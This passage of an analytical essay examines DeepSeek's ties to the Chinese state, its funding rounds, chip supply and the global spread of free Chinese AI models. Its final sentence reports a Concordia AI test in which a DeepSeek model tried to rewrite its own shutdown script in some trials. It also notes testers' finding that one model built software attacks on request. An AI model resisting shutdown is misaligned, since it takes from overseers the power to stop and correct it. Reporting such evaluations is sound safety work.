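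Favour at home also made DeepSeek more suspect abroad. Bishop wrote on 27 January that the company had "a massive target on its back", presumably for Washington, since he was discussing American export controls. John Moolenaar, one of the leaders of the House Select Committee on China, responded to the model's release by warning of "CCP [Chinese Communist Party] control behind the company". Domino Theory reported that Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a ban on DeepSeek with fines of up to $1 million. Xi's handshake did not prove Moolenaar right, but it gave critics a picture to use, and the reported travel limits made DeepSeek look more like a state asset. The company was still under scrutiny a year later, when Bishop (2026) headed an issue *DeepSeek distilling Open AI?*.

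### Huawei chips and Nvidia chips

Official favour also seemed to bring pressure to use Chinese chips. In August 2025 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei's chips, and that the decision followed government pressure on Chinese technology companies. But in Analyse Podcast's *How to Actually Read the China’s AI Ecosystem with Jing Yang* (2026), Yang, the outlet's Asia bureau chief, said that although many people assumed the government had ordered DeepSeek to work with Huawei, "it's actually the opposite". She said DeepSeek had made the choice before Huawei knew about it, and had spent much of 2025 adapting its models and software.

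Yang's account is later and more specific, and a company short of Nvidia chips had good reason to look for an alternative without being told to. General pressure may still have made the choice easier.

The state has more control over DeepSeek's supply of American chips. Chinese companies needed permission from Beijing as well as Washington to buy Nvidia's H200. According to China AI Dispatch, Beijing was preparing in July 2026 to approve purchases of fewer than 200,000 H200s for training, and the named buyers included DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Good standing with the leadership could therefore help DeepSeek get chips that it could not get with money alone.

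### Who paid for DeepSeek

Liang funded DeepSeek from his own fortune for its first three years and took no outside investment. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Information, he changed his mind after Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software flaws, in April 2026. That suggests he was worried about falling behind a competitor and had not simply been told to accept state investment.

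Early reports nevertheless suggested something like a state takeover. In May, Lazarus (2026) wrote in Fortune that DeepSeek's first outside funding had come "from the Chinese government". There was also speculation that the "Big Fund", the state's main investor in semiconductors, would lead the round. Jiang and Chen (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that when the round closed in June, the largest investor was Liang himself, who put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, contributed 1 billion yuan.

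The terms gave Liang more control than the sums alone would suggest. According to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, every investor except the state fund had to put its money into an entity that Liang held, give up its votes and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. Tencent invested ten times as much as the fund and got worse terms, so the state clearly received special treatment. But the fund's 1 billion yuan bought only about 0.25 per cent of DeepSeek, which was worth about 400 billion yuan after the deal. Unless the stake came with a veto or other special powers, the fund could not outvote Liang.

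Liang had described his plans to investors in May, in an online meeting that lasted more than three hours. A transcript leaked on 23 July, and Sinocism (2026) published an English translation made by the AI model Claude and edited by the newsletter. The Low Down, another newsletter, translated part of the question session. Asked whether DeepSeek resembled Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, Liang reportedly replied that Bell Labs did not have to make money and DeepSeek did, because "the government won't give me a single cent". He expected a few hundred million dollars of revenue from businesses that year. He also said that DeepSeek's first aim was to build models that would help its own researchers develop the next version faster.

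Liang has not confirmed the transcript, but it is consistent with what Jiang and Chen reported more than a month before the leak, that he used the May meeting to stress research towards artificial general intelligence. If the remark about the government is genuine, Liang probably meant that he could not count on subsidies, which would also reassure investors that he took revenue seriously. He cannot have meant that DeepSeek would take no state money, because the state fund invested in that round.

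The leak disrupted the second round, which was already under way. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek told some prospective investors it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. Liang was hardly taking orders from his investors if he could keep Tencent and state institutions waiting for such a reason. DeepSeek later resumed the round, and by the end of October it had raised twice as much as in the first.

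| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| National AI fund | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| All state investors | 2% of the total | about 27% of the total |

The state's share of the money rose sharply to 27% in the second round, which is the best evidence in 2026 for calling DeepSeek a state champion. The new investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, and the state institutions that joined them put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan each. But state investors' share of the company is much smaller than their share of the round. In July DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. If it got that, state investors acquired at most about 5% of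 the company in the second round, and they may have given up their votes, as most investors did in the first.

DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to take so much money. It doubled its target partway through the round, partly to prepare for a possible collapse in AI investment and partly because Nvidia chips were getting more expensive. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) put the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips at 19 million yuan, up from 15 million four months earlier and more than five times the price in most other countries.

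## Free Chinese models and US–China competition abroad

DeepSeek gives its models away. On 27 January 2025 Bishop called this "a brilliant move". He added that, whatever the Trump administration decided about export controls, the likely result was "an even greater split over AI", with the United States and its close friends on one side and the rest of the world on the other. He expected the split to be widest with the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

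DeepSeek's Chinese competitors seem to have agreed with its decision to release R1 openly. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, reports in *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* that Baidu and Moonshot AI had kept most of their work closed but began to release it openly in the months after R1.

### The argument of May 2025

Bishop (2025) developed the idea in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* on 21 May, about a week after the US Commerce Department made two decisions about chips. The department warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, risked breaking American export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. It also announced that it would withdraw the AI diffusion rule.

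The Biden administration had issued that rule in its last days, and companies would have had to comply from 15 May. It let eighteen close allies buy advanced AI chips almost freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and barred China and other countries under US arms embargoes from buying any. In effect, it drew the line that Bishop had described in January between America's close friends and nearly everyone else.

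Bishop thought DeepSeek had given Chinese leaders the chance to mount a global version of "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's phrase for the Communists' strategy in the Chinese Civil War. They were too weak to take the cities, so they built up their strength in rural areas first. In Bishop's analogy, the United States is the city, and the countryside is the large part of the world that wants good AI but cannot easily pay for it. China could offer these countries an excellent model for free. He wrote that most of them do "not really care about Chinese data collection and narrative shaping". If they adopted the model, China would gain economically and geopolitically, and it might also gain a more powerful way to spread its views than almost any it already had.

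He also thought the Chinese strategy might not work if the United States supplied the world with better chips and "better free models". The American "chokehold" was Nvidia's chips, and China would not be able to make enough chips even for its own market for the next few years.

Bishop quoted the Chinese commerce ministry, which called the Ascend guidance "unilateral bullying" and threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce it. A company outside China that used Ascend chips might therefore break American law, and might also break Chinese law if it cooperated with American investigators. As evidence of China's ambitions, Bishop quoted the official account of an April meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, at which Xi promised to help the Global South improve its technology.

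Bishop inferred these motives and presented them as inference. He said Chinese leaders "may see" an opportunity, and he used "I think" when he said American policymakers had noticed it and changed the diffusion rule partly in response. There were other reasons to drop the rule. The Commerce Department complained that it burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status, and its limits would have complicated the very large chip sales the administration was arranging to the Middle East. The complaint about offended countries fits Bishop's theory, since those were the countries China might win over, but it would have been reasonable even if DeepSeek had never existed.

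### The same plan from the Chinese side

Four months later the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng used the same phrase from Mao. Di teaches international relations at Renmin University in Beijing and often talks to government officials. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he urged China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, "even at a loss if necessary". He called this "land-grabbing" and compared it to the way Chinese factories had cut the world price of manufactured goods.

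Di was recommending a policy, so his essay does not prove that Beijing had one. He wrote only that China's open approach was "objectively" frustrating American hopes of a monopoly, which describes its effect. The essay does show that Bishop's reading had a basis in Chinese thinking.

Bishop expected a chip shortage lasting years, while Di thought China could go on the counterattack in chips within five. Di cared most about data. He believed the winner would be the country whose AI collected data and earned money from the six billion people outside China and the United States. Giving models away is an odd way to achieve this, because when a hospital in Kenya runs a downloaded model on its own computers, its data normally stays there and the Chinese developer earns nothing. The developer gets data and money from people who use its own app or paid service. But the way a model words its answers,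 including any political slant, comes with the download, so free models serve Bishop's "narrative shaping" better than Di's goal of collecting data.

### Who downloads the models

When Bishop made his argument, Chinese models were still behind in total downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and sorted them by where their developers are headquartered.

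| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2025 | 97 million | 177 million |
| Total downloads by March 2026 | 1,150 million | 723 million |

China took the lead in late July 2025, two months after Bishop's article. By February 2026, developers were basing 70% of new derivatives (adapted versions of existing models) on Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, the Chinese share of text processed by open models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

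Downloads are a rough measure of use because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and run it for thousands of people. Totals also depend on what one counts. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites a figure of more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese models, almost nine times Lambert and Brand's total of four months earlier. But Lambert and Brand found the same trend in every measure they tried, and automated downloads alone are unlikely to explain a trend that large.

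Alibaba's Qwen family, not DeepSeek, accounted for most downloads of Chinese models, with 942 million of 1.15 billion. This is largely because Alibaba releases many small models that run on modest computers. These suit poorer countries better than DeepSeek's giant models do. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. Qwen already had over 100,000 derivatives.

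These figures don't show whether the "countryside" is adopting Chinese AI, because they record where a model comes from and not where its users live. Many of the best-documented users are in the "city". AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reported that the technology chief of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, switched to a Chinese model for much of his daily work in July 2026. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, acknowledged that it had built an assistant on a Chinese model, and the delivery company DoorDash was giving Chinese AI its "lower-level work", according to Gordon's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026). The American legal AI firm Harvey built its first in-house model on another Chinese model, according to Chen's *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (2026), published in China's state-run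 Global Times. Bishop had expected countries to split over Chinese AI, but its price has drawn customers even in the United States, which he expected to be the most resistant.

### Censorship, data and security

Bishop's claim that most of the world doesn't care about Chinese censorship is consistent with the growing use of Chinese models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) contradicts early critics, who expected censorship to hold those models back. Still, people who use a cheap model may dislike the censorship and put up with it. Others, such as a programmer who wants help with a spreadsheet, may never ask about a censored topic like Tiananmen Square.

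Censorship is also easier to change in an open model than in an app, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. Bishop was right to worry about defaults, since most users will not change them. But a government or company with some technical skill does not have to accept Beijing's version of history.

The same freedom makes the models harder to secure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025 and warned that its security weaknesses and censorship could endanger developers, consumers and American national security. CAISI also acknowledged that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models. A later Chinese model was better in some respects. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known attacks took control of GLM-5.2 when working as an agent,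 and the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused when testers set it to build working attacks on software, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also remove its refusals altogether.

James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, thinks organisations should be cautious about models whose training outsiders cannot examine. "We might not know what's in there," he told Krywko (2026) in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. He added that the models might send users' data home, though he had not found any that did.

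### Better chips and better free models

Bishop was right that China would stay short of chips. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions within days of unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. But the shortage has not stopped Chinese companies from training large models on Chinese hardware. Gordon reported that Meituan, a food delivery company, had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on domestic chips.

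The shortage also matters less abroad than Bishop's argument implied. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that a company releasing its weights can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for. Foreign hosting companies supply the machines, which often contain Nvidia chips. Just loading K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A country that can buy more Nvidia chips can therefore run more Chinese AI. In an introduction to Di's essay, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, wondered whether Washington's new enthusiasm for spreading American technology might inadvertently help its Chinese competitors. This weakens the first half of Bishop's remedy, because better chips win countries over to American AI only if the models they run are also American.

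Much therefore depends on the second half, better free models. The best American models are still ahead of the Chinese ones, but their developers keep them closed. US and British government testers have measured the gap. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers an American test, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) covers work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Shen (2026) reported on a joint study in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

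| Chinese model | What testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | overall ability (CAISI) | about 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | overall ability (CAISI) | level with GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | narrow hacking skills (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months behind |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | hacking skills (CAISI and UK AISI) | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models |

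The gap in hacking had narrowed from the British institute's estimate of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a public set of school mathematics problems, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test that asked models to rewrite programs in another language, it scored 41.7% against GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private one is probably the better guide to performance on new tasks. A six-month gap hardly matters to a clinic that needs its records summarised, though it might matter to an army or an intelligence service.

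American companies have also released open models, some of them popular. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super drew 17 to 20 times the downloads they would expect for models of that size, while DeepSeek's V3.2 drew far fewer than expected for its size. Amazon has released an open model called Ergo, which took 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the world's top open model as soon as the company released the weights, which it did on 4 November. The United States now has good free models, but nineteen months after Bishop's article it probably does not have the best one.

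### Kimi K3 and "DeepSeek 2.0"

When Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July 2026, much of January 2025 seemed to repeat itself. Xinhua reported that K3 ranked third on a combined set of tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Axios cautioned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early tests might exaggerate K3's reliability, and the hacking results a week later revealed a large weakness.

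The notes to the *Sharp China* episode in Sinocism's *Kimi Madness* list "DeepSeek 2.0 concerns" among investors and policymakers. Investors were again asking whether American companies could stay ahead by outspending everyone else. Gordon reported that TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fell 7% and SoftBank 9%, though chip shares had already been falling. Nvidia was down only 1.2% that afternoon, compared with nearly 17% on the day of the DeepSeek crash. A strong free model also threatens other companies that make free models, and Moonshot's Chinese competitor Z.ai had one of the worst falls, losing almost 30% in Hong Kong.

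The episode's other subjects included the "incoherent" American approach to open models, Xi's speech on AI, and the infrastructure of the Global South, all close to Bishop's concerns in May 2025. In January 2025 Washington was debating which chips to keep from China. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes a later debate over whether to stop Americans from using Chinese models. A ban would be hard to enforce once thousands of people had copies, and American companies that had built products on the models would have to replace the models.

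Officials responded faster to K3 than they had to R1. The British and American institutes published their assessment of K3 about a week after its launch. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 just as quickly in 2025, but the results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders failed to reach a decision.

Moonshot's October model, K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth overall in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It cost only $10 per million tokens but used 150 million to complete the tests, against a median of 87 million, so its answers cost more than the list price suggests.

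### Beijing's conditions

Bishop assumed China would want to give its models to as many countries as possible. Xi encouraged open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models containing restricted technology when companies deploy them overseas, but not foreigners' access to models through an online service. Days later an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing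 them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft would therefore require official permission for the free models Bishop thought so powerful, rather than ban them. Di would probably find it sensible to do this while leaving online services alone, since they bring in data and revenue and a Chinese company can switch them off.

DeepSeek has added conditions of its own. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, a model approved for its online service needs separate approval before anyone can download the weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. The difference matters because DeepSeek can keep its filters on for its own service but cannot control what people do with a downloaded copy. In a test by the research organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting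 it down in 12% of trials when the provider's filters were on, and in 40% when they were off.
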